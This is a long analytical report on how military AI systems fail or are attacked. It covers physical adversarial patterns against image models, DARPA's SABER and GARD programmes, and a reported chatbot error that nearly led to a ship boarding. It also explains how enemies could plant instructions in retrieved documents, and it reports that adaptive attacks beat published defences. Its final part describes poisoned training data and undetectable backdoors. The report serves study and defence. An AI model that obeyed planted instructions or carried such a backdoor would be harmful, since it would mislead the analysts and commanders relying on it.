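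An enemy who can send pictures to the target model can also use its answers to search for an adversarial example, because each answer shows which side of the decision boundary a picture is on. If the model also returns probabilities, he can see whether a change has brought him closer. Chistyakova and Pautov combine queries with a substitute, a small model trained to copy the target's answers on pictures similar to the one under attack. They find an adversarial example for the substitute and try it on the target. If it fails, they add the target's answer to the substitute's training data and search a smaller area. They prove that this process succeeds within a fixed number of rounds, provided the substitute reproduces the target's answers with enough confidence. The proof applies to digital images and to a target that keeps answering. An enemy can't query a model aboard a patrol aircraft,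 but he may be able to query a civilian version of the same product.

Many companies start from a published base model and adapt it to the customer's task, which gives the enemy a much better substitute. He can download the base model, adapt it with his own pictures of ships and attack the result. He would then know the design and much of the original training, which puts him somewhere in the middle rows of the table, or perhaps higher if adaptation changed few of the weights. The same pattern may also fool products that two navies bought from different suppliers, if both products started from the same public weights.

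### From digital images to painted objects

In all of these experiments, the attacker could edit the image directly. In the field, an attacker usually has to change a physical object and let the sensor capture it. Distance, viewing angle, glare and weather then affect how those changes appear in the image the model receives.

Some patterns survive this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle whose markings made an image model classify it as a rifle. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study introduced earlier, cites an experiment in which a model classified an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. In that experiment, which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018, black and white stickers produced the chosen wrong label in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving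 car. That success rate is high for a physical attack, but a road sign is flat and faces the camera at short range. A vehicle seen from a drone at 3,000 metres may occupy a few dozen pixels, and a pattern on its roof would shrink to a few blurred dots. An attacker can enlarge the pattern to compensate, but only up to the size of the vehicle.

Each kind of sensor also limits what the attacker can do. Paint that works against a daylight camera may be invisible to an infrared camera, which records heat, so he would have to insulate or warm parts of the surface. A radar image depends on how a target's shape and materials reflect radio waves, which he can change with reflective or absorbent panels. To deceive sonar, he would need to alter an echo or a ship's engine noise. In each case he can calculate the ideal change on a computer, but building an object that produces it is a separate engineering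 problem. A success rate measured by editing radar data is therefore little evidence that anyone can build the reflectors.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, accepts that this gap between laboratory and operational results exists, and its SABER programme aims to measure it. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve and calls it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's web page, adds that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

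SABER plans two exercises of nine months, each with four rounds of experiments. In the first, a red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strike. Delay and mission failure are more useful measures to a commander than the share of images a model gets wrong, because a vehicle can misread many images and still arrive on time. The red team starts without passwords, model weights or hidden access. It may use printed patterns, cyber intrusion or electronic interference, as long as the attack works through the AI, so directly seizing the steering doesn't count. DARPA will score the team on cost and time as well as damage, which should help show whether an engineered attack is worth the effort for an enemy.

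The exercises also vary what the attacker knows. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last presumably for an attacker who cannot send queries. The exercises cover classification and detection models but not generative AI, and they assess weaknesses without developing defences. Results may take some time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026, and in May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attack techniques and field tests.

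### Cheaper ways to cause the same error

An enemy can use a decoy without knowing anything about the model. If an inflatable tank looks enough like a real one, the model labels it "tank", which is a correct interpretation of the picture. Nets and ordinary camouflage paint break up an object's outline, and smoke hides it. Jamming can drown out a radar echo or cut the link that carries a drone's video. An enemy can also spoof satellite navigation by transmitting false signals that make a receiver miscalculate its position. The ship-recognition model may then identify a frigate correctly while the mission system plots it 20 kilometres from its true position.

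Russia has laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This method requires no substitute model or gradient. Tyres work until the supplier trains the model on aircraft covered in them, whereas a pattern calculated for one model may fail after the next update.

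Weather can cause similar errors without any enemy action. Snow, for example, roughly halved Maven's reported accuracy on tanks. The National Academies chapter gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing conditions because it has no training data from them. It also describes slower changes, such as dirt on a lens, a changing landscape or an update to the sensor's software. Models cannot reliably detect that an input is unlike anything in their training, so the crew may get a confident label without any warning. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, ask how well models that identify targets perform when conditions drift away from the training data. They think suppliers' marketing claims go well beyond what is known about this.

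If the AI on a patrol aircraft misses a frigate, the crew may never learn whether the cause was a pattern designed to fool the AI, ordinary camouflage or salt on the camera window. An enemy can exploit this uncertainty by deceiving the AI in bad weather, when the crew already expects errors.

### Which of these matters more in war?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. This may seem at odds with their table, and they acknowledge that accuracy of either 8% or 18% would be enough to disrupt operations, but their conclusion rests on how an enemy would deliver the attack. To edit pixels, he must first get into the network, where he could do something more destructive. Otherwise he must build a physical pattern, which requires knowledge of the model, and there are often cheaper and more effective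 ways to hide.

The National Academies chapter also says that conventional threats, such as software flaws and insiders, often outweigh the new ones that come with AI. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, is less willing to rank them separately. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he says that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks. For example, an intruder might steal a model's weights by conventional hacking and use them to design a better paint pattern. Bastian also told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

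The RAND argument is weakest where it claims that an intruder would prefer something more destructive. If he shuts down the network, the operator notices and switches to other methods, but if he makes the model miss one type of launcher, the operator may go on trusting it for weeks. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that an intruder could manipulate data subtly and keep his access. Whether he would prefer this depends on his plans, and it seems unsafe to assume that he wouldn't.

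Human review also provides limited protection against hiding. In the RAND scenario, analysts can look at only a small part of the incoming data, so the model screens everything and people check what it flags. Any analyst would notice a garish patch on a truck, but if the patch works, the model doesn't flag the picture and no analyst opens it. A false alarm, by contrast, reaches someone who can reject it. The RAND study examined only hiding and left decoys for later work, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't extend to attacks that flood analysts with false targets.

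On the published evidence, RAND is probably right that an enemy will try nets and decoys first, since they cost little and also fool people. An operator with limited time for trials should begin with these and with bad weather, which is certain to come. But commercial AI weakens the argument that knowledge of the model is hard to get, since a public base model gives the enemy much of it. As with the painted decks, one working pattern can also hide many vehicles. The danger is greatest where a model screens material that no human will otherwise see, and operators who use a model this way have good reason to test engineered patterns too, even before SABER reports its results.

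### Training a model on attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training. During training, developers generate attacks against the model and add the altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. They repeat this as the model changes, because new weights have new weak points. Chistyakova and Pautov say that adversarial training gives the strongest protection among empirical methods. Certified robustness offers mathematical proof within stated limits, but it tends to slow a model down or reduce its accuracy.

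Adversarial training protects detectors only partially. Researchers usually score a detector by average precision, which combines how many of the real objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct. One recent form of adversarial training raised this score by 10 to 15 points for two widely used detectors on digitally attacked pictures. In a separate physical test with printed patches, a detector trained this way scored 22 points higher than the undefended detector. The two results come from different sets of pictures, so the larger gain in the physical test does not show that printed patches are easier to stop.

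A model trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another. According to *PBCAT* (2025), most defences against physical attacks deal only with patches, the simplest kind, and not with patterns that cover a whole surface, such as specially printed clothing. An enemy who can paint an entire hull could use such a pattern instead of a patch.

A defence's reported success also depends on how hard the testers tried to defeat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) got past thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one, although the defences' inventors had tested them and reported good results. An enemy can do the same once he learns which defence is in use. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that some studies compare defences by how often they locate the patch, which is a poor guide to whether the detector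 still finds the object. A buyer should ask how often the detector still finds the object when the attacker knows about the defence.

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) looked for defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* says that existing defences worked only against particular attacks. As the programme wound down, DARPA official Matt Turek said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). "State-of-the-art" means that the defences compare well with others, but not that they stop most attacks. What GARD left to the public is largely for testing, including a test bed called Armory and a collection of photographs of printed patches. A year later DARPA launched SABER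 because it believed that the risks in the field were still largely unknown.

Adversarial training is also harder with a closed commercial model, because it changes the weights and normally only the supplier can do that. The operator may not want to tell the supplier which enemy patterns it has collected. Zhang and colleagues considered a different defence, in which the operator splits the training data, trains several models and keeps all but one in reserve. If the enemy steals the weights of the model in service, the operator switches to another. But each model learns from less data and is therefore weaker, and they judged that this defence usually does more harm than good.

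Repairing a model quickly may matter more than any single defence. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, in which each side's equipment failed repeatedly and the side that adapted faster gained the advantage. Once someone has noticed an attack, updating the model to resist that particular pattern is often trivial, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the update can reach the field within hours. Noticing the attack can take far longer, because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts.

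### Combining several sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors because an enemy who has fooled the camera may still show up on radar. The benefit depends on how many models must detect a target before the system raises an alert. Suppose the camera model misses a camouflaged launcher 80% of the time, the radar model 20% and the radio-signal model 50%, and their errors are independent. If one detection is enough, the launcher escapes only 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8% of the time. But if each model also raises a false alarm at 5% of empty sites, the combined system does so at about 14% of them. Requiring two models to agree cuts false alarms to under 1% and makes decoys less effective, but the launcher then escapes half the time.

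The assumption that sensors fail independently is the one most likely to be wrong. An enemy can hide a launcher from several sensors at once by putting it under a net that blocks both light and heat and ordering its crew to keep radio silence. Spoofed navigation signals can also disrupt how the system combines sensor reports, because it matches them by position. If one sensor's position is wrong, a single ship may appear as two, each seen by only one sensor.

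Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* includes a digital test on 20 simulated street scenes in which the attacker altered both the image and the depth data.

| | No attack, undefended | Attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects correctly detected | 94% | 75% | 94% | 83% |
| False objects per scene | 1.0 | 22.6 | 1.5 | 13.7 |
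| Average precision (maximum 1) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The second kind of data did not stop the attack, and the defence recovered less than half of the lost detections. The main damage came from false detections. On a battlefield, nearly 14 false targets per scene could occupy analysts as effectively as a field of decoys. The sample is small and the scenes are artificial, so the results are weak evidence about any fielded system. SABER should provide a harder test, since DARPA has told its red teams to consider effects on several sensors at once, and the ground vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, laser ranging, radar and satellite navigation.

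## How do language models and AI agents go wrong in intelligence and command work?

In September 2026 CNN reported that a chatbot's error had nearly led an armed US party to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials discovered that the claim came from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

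The account rests on four unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's story, two described an armed party preparing to board and two said aircraft were already in the air. No published account mentions an enemy's involvement. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine whether the tool was a commercial or government product, although a former senior official told it that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge whether the chatbot mistook one kind of industrial pump for another or invented the cargo.

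### From a manifest to a boarding party

The case began when Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst asked a chatbot to assess it, and the answer drew on both open sources and classified intercepts. Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the two. Israel National News reports that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst entered the combined material. If the analyst chose the material, they would at least have known what was in it.

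The table shows how the error passed from one step to the next. The last column lists checks that could have stopped it, though nobody has said publicly which of them the command already had.

| Step | What happened, according to CNN's sources | A check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest | Have a cargo or nuclear specialist read the manifest |
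| Answer | The chatbot wrongly identified nuclear components | Trace the claim to a particular line or intercept |
| Write-up | The analyst used AI again to produce a standard report | Mark the AI's contribution and attach the sources |
| Distribution | The report went out across the military | Have a second analyst open the sources before release |
| Planning | Commanders prepared to intercept the ship | Require separate confirmation before risking a clash |
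| Final review | Officials looked more closely and stopped the operation | This check worked |

The write-up probably did more damage than it appears to have done. It added no new error, but the result was "formatted like any other" report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. Busy readers normally take a standard format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources. Here AI supplied the format with almost no effort, and nothing in the report gave readers reason to ask how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

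Officials caught the error on review, but only at the last stage, when correcting it took the most resources, and perhaps only because the claim of nuclear components on a Chinese ship was so alarming. A wrong estimate of how much fuel a port holds might not get a second look. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Hindustan Times, citing the same story, reports that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying their output.

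Three Democratic senators have asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. The material the senators released does not independently establish the reported failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Two House Democrats have since cited the near-boarding in a letter to the president and asked for a White House briefing by 11 November, FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports.

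### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. Likely continuations are often true because the training text contains many true statements. But when a model describes a ship's cargo from its manifest, nothing in this process checks the finished sentence against what is in the hold. If the manifest is vague, the model can still produce a sentence that reads as smoothly as a well-supported one. Engineers call such fabricated output a hallucination.

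Giving the model documents to consult reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The model may still attach one ship's cargo to another ship's name, or turn "could be used in a centrifuge" into "centrifuge component", and a reader who sees only the answer cannot detect these errors.

Rare events make this worse. Suppose a tool examines the manifests of 10,000 ships, one of which carries nuclear components. The tool recognises such a cargo 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other ships. It will flag about 100 ships with no nuclear components and almost certainly the one that has them, so roughly 99 in 100 alarms will be false, although the tool is "99% accurate". An analyst should treat an alarm only as a reason to read the manifest.

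A model can also give a wrong answer by accurately repeating bad data. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. The House letter's examples of AI misuse include a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children. Neither letter establishes what part AI played. If the reports about Minab are right, a better language model would not have helped, because the fault was in the geographical data.

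### Instructions hidden in documents

An enemy who wanted a false nuclear alarm, or wanted a real shipment to pass unnoticed, could try to cause the same kind of error, for example by prompt injection.

Many tools for analysts work by retrieval. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the analyst's question and adds them to the model's input, along with the question and the supplier's standing instructions. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are part of the same sequence, and the model takes them into account only because training has made it likely to.

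Conventional software can keep data separate from commands. A well-written database program accepts a customer's name through a channel that never executes commands, so it treats any command in the name as ordinary text. A language model has no such channel, because it processes every word in the same computation and any word can influence the output. Suppliers can't simply train a model to disregard every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to act on those instructions. Military files are full of orders, and a staff officer who asks for a list of what a new order requires needs the model to treat the order's instructions as real requirements.

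An enemy can exploit this by putting text where the tool is likely to retrieve it, perhaps on a shipping company's web page or in a message he expects someone to intercept. The text includes instructions for the model on how to describe the cargo. He needs no access to the classified network, because the operator's own collection system brings the document in. The analyst may never see the instructions, because the tool is meant to save her from reading the sources. A Cipher Brief opinion article on AI in national security warns that stale, poisoned or badly labelled documents can turn retrieval into a new way to attack.

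### How often injection succeeds

The largest recent measurement of indirect prompt injection comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026). In the contest, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 advanced models, in 41 scenarios in which the models used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants could attack only by hiding instructions in outside material that the model would read. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

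Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because an enemy can try more than once. If he plants 200 documents, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because the contestants' failures include many clumsy experiments, while a skilled attacker would plant only documents that had worked in rehearsal. It could also be lower, because a real attacker usually doesn't learn whether his document was even retrieved.

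As with image models, an enemy could practise attacks on a commercial product and then use them against a military one. This looks feasible because some attack strategies in the contest worked across several families of models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. The commercial and military products may also be closely related, if the former official's remark to CNN is accurate.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

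Developers have proposed many defences, and most did very well in their developers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve of them, some designed to stop injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the designer's restrictions. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attacks that adapt to each defence. A program or a person writes a candidate attack, sees how the model responds, then keeps what came closest and revises it. The original evaluations of most of the twelve had reported attacker success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

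Spotlighting, one of the defences, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest and adds an instruction to heed the trusted part. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. A fixed list of known attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human contestants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Defences for image models had failed against adaptive attacks in the same way years earlier.

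Training a model on past attacks helps somewhat. According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a model trained on hand-written attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, even in a scenario included in its training. Google therefore trains Gemini on a much broader set of automatically generated attacks, but a Gemini model still had the worst result in the later contest.

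One defence did hold in a more recent study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and built an AI attacker that refined its approach over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

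Ordinary code can stop a chatbot from revealing a password, because a program can recognise a password. It can also block forbidden words, unapproved recipients or dangerous commands, and military buyers should insist on it for those purposes. It helps the ship analyst much less. No filter can determine whether the sentence "the cargo includes centrifuge parts" is true, so a false judgement will pass if it uses permitted words.

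The adaptive experiments may overstate what an enemy can do in the field, because they let the attacker query the defended system as often as he liked. An intelligence service could rarely do that with a classified tool, but it would have money, patience and skilled staff, which the older tests left out. A supplier's claim to block 99% of a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that its system would withstand attacks by a hostile state.

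### Seeding the open sources

An enemy can also publish false news stories where analysts' tools will find them. A detector that looks for hidden commands will miss these stories because they contain no commands. The stories can poison a model's training data too, which has longer-lasting effects.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned in February 2025 that the network was probably designed to manipulate AI models. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, then asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had published. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's articles as sources, and 56 of 450 answers linked directly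 to its stories.

NewsGuard's method raises such figures. NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure when they tested four chatbots for a 2025 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their test, 5% of answers repeated the disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attributed most of these references to gaps in the available information, where few reliable outlets had covered a subject and the network's pages were among the only ones to find.

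That explanation is more worrying for intelligence analysts than for the general public. Thousands of reliable pages discuss a famous battle, but perhaps three mention what a small freighter loaded last Tuesday. An enemy could write all three, or publish one invented story on forty sites, and a tool that counts sources would treat the repetition as confirmation.

NewsGuard (2025) later tested 11 chatbots on false claims that spread that June, some of them about the war between Israel and Iran. Of 330 answers, 28% contained false information, 12% gave no useful response and 60% refuted the claim. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. An analyst whose tool had already repeated that claim as true might find a report of a Chinese ship with nuclear components more plausible.

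Newer results are mixed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the US public broadcaster NPR, found that chatbots did "surprisingly well", in the words of its headline. Companies responded to the failures NPR did find by saying that such questions are rare and untypical of normal use. That defence is fair for a consumer product but weak for a military tool, because analysts routinely ask about contested events. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major chatbot errors in the first five months of a test begun in February 2026. Some chatbots said that pictures taken elsewhere were from Iran or Israel. Full Fact considers chatbots unreliable for checking breaking news, though its count does not give an error rate without the number of questions asked.

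Armed forces have a strong reason to accept the exposure. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that a tool with access to more data is generally more useful, which encourages them to mix commercial and open material with their own intelligence. It gives the Chinese ship as an example of the risk, but the case fits only in part, because nobody has shown that the open-source material was false. The case does show how mixing sources can affect a reader's judgement. When a web page and a secret intercept appear in the same paragraph, the reader may trust the web page as much as the intercept.

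### When the model chooses the next step

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an AI agent goes on to the next step by itself. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched its Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

Richard and colleagues point out that an agent chooses which sources to query and uses each output as the input to its next step. In the ship case, an agent might search for the freighter's name, find a false story, then query a database of nuclear suppliers and return a partial match with the ship's owner. The match looks like independent evidence, although the agent would not have looked for it without the false story. A commander shown a final option that cites six sources would have to reconstruct the search to discover that five of them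 depend on the first.

Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, then all n steps succeed with probability rⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% reliability this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 200 steps it is about 13%. To complete 50 steps without error 95% of the time, an agent could fail no more than about once in every 1,000 steps.

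If a check finds and repairs four errors in five, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Agents already correct some of their mistakes. If an agent misspells a file name in a search, it gets an error message and can try again. But a wrong identification of cargo produces no error message, so the errors that remain tend to be the plausible ones.

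The assumption that errors are independent also fails when an opponent is involved. One planted document, read at step 3 of a 50-step task, can steer the remaining 47 steps. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, a false statement may reappear a week later without the document that introduced it. The harm depends on the agent's permissions. A chatbot that has read a hostile document can mislead its user, while an agent that can send messages or change files may also leak the material it was analysing or alter a colleague's plan.

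When several agents work together, one may hand part of its work to another, which speeds up activity and leaves people less time before a failure appears on a commander's display, as Richard and colleagues note. Two agents can also produce plans that are each reasonable but cannot both be carried out, such as assigning the same tanker aircraft to separate missions. Agents are also hard to test because testers cannot know in advance which sources and tools an agent will choose.

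### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The usual safeguard is a person who approves the result. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight, and CNN's sources gave reasons to agree. Intelligence officials said rapid adoption puts analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, the Indian Express reports. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. These are insiders' impressions. Experiments give a more detailed picture, although most come from other professions.

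Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

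The closest experiment to military work is in Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI or a human. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The result partly supports the complaint about inexperienced analysts, but the experience that matters may be with AI rather than with intelligence work. A short course that teaches staff how to use a chatbot, but not how it fails, might leave them with the level of knowledge at which people are most likely to rely on it too much.

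In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on office work with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. On one task, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without AI. That task required them to reconcile a spreadsheet with interview notes, which is similar to comparing a manifest with an intercept. Newer models might well solve that problem, but they have their own weak points, which users still have to find.

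Even so, the case for AI with human review is serious. Staff working without AI also make mistakes, some of them terrible. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after CIA staff placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address. Military databases still showed the embassy at its former site, later checks missed the mistake, and three people died. AI, though imperfect, can also search material that would otherwise go unread because nobody has time to open it.

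Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people with AI generally did better than people without it. But the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, especially when the task was to make a decision rather than create something. It tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and better than people alone where people were stronger, which suggests that reviewers often fail to recognise when they should overrule the AI.

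None of these experiments tested trained analysts reviewing a chatbot's intelligence report during a war, and none included an enemy trying to mislead both the analyst and the chatbot. The average benefit could therefore disappear in the most important cases, because an enemy will choose subjects of which the analyst has little independent knowledge.

Whether review is good enough depends on the proportion of errors it catches. Suppose staff working alone get 5 assessments in 100 wrong, and AI drafts are wrong 8 times in 100. The unit does better with AI if reviewers correct 6 of the 8 errors, leaving 2, but worse if they are hurried and correct only 2, leaving 6. The benefit can disappear even when review works well, because AI raises output. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Outlook India, made a similar complaint: "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." If the unit produces 300 assessments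 instead of 100, with 2 errors per 100, it sends out 6 false ones instead of 5.

An operator can measure that proportion by inserting known errors into routine drafts and counting how many reviewers find at normal working speed. The operator can also state what a reviewer must verify, as The Cipher Brief recommends, which is much more useful than asking for general approval. For the Chinese ship, the reviewer might have had to open the manifest, find the line describing the cargo, and confirm it with a source the chatbot had not used.

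## What can be planted in a model, altered in its hardware or copied from it?

When a chatbot misreads a ship's manifest, a reviewer can catch the mistake by checking the manifest. A deliberately corrupted model is harder to catch because it may answer correctly for months and fail only when an attacker wants it to. An attacker can corrupt a model during training or while it runs on a server. Once the model is in service, an attacker can also copy it or recover some of what it learned.

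### Poisoned training data

An enemy who can add to a model's training data can train it to follow a rule he has chosen. Suppose he slips 300 photographs of frigates into the ship model's training set, each with an orange square on the deck and the label "trawler". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these pictures, and the easiest way to do that is to link orange squares to trawlers. The other pictures contain no such squares, so they don't weaken the link. The finished model labels ordinary frigates correctly and passes its tests, but the enemy can make it label a frigate as a trawler by spreading a square orange tarpaulin on the deck. The hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the orange square is its trigger. Unlike in an evasion attack, the enemy doesn't have to find a weakness the model already has, because he has planted one of his choice in advance.

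Language models learn partly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, which would be enormous for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean text.

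The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. The team suggest that a model may need a certain number of training steps on poisoned text before it learns the rule.

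In these models the trigger produced only gibberish, which any user would notice. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. Smaller tests showed the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with another, planted during later training, that made a model answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. Nobody has shown that 250 web pages could make a model misjudge one shipping company's cargo. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so the study does not support ExecutiveGov's report that the method works on a model "of any size". The researchers also assumed that the poisoned documents reached the training set, but a supplier's filters might well remove pages of random fragments.

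For a military system, the smaller sets of examples used to adapt a model may be an easier target than its original training data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather such examples through outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate. An infiltrator hired to label ship photographs, for instance, could corrupt the examples directly, without publishing anything for developers to collect.

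### Why a search may find nothing

In some cases, a navy can't find a backdoor in a model however hard it tests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, giving two constructions in which the attacker is whoever trains the model, such as a dishonest supplier.

The first backdoor works on any classifier. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In a picture, the code could be stored in the last digits of the pixel values, where nobody would see it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, an assumption much of online commerce also relies on. But the proof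 covers only testers who are limited to querying the model, and a tester with the weights might notice the added check.

The second construction withstands a tester who has both the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but secretly rigs the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, provided that two mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other is finding a hidden cluster in a random network. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: those built on "random Fourier features" and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It does not cover the deep networks in commercial products, but nobody has proved those safe either.

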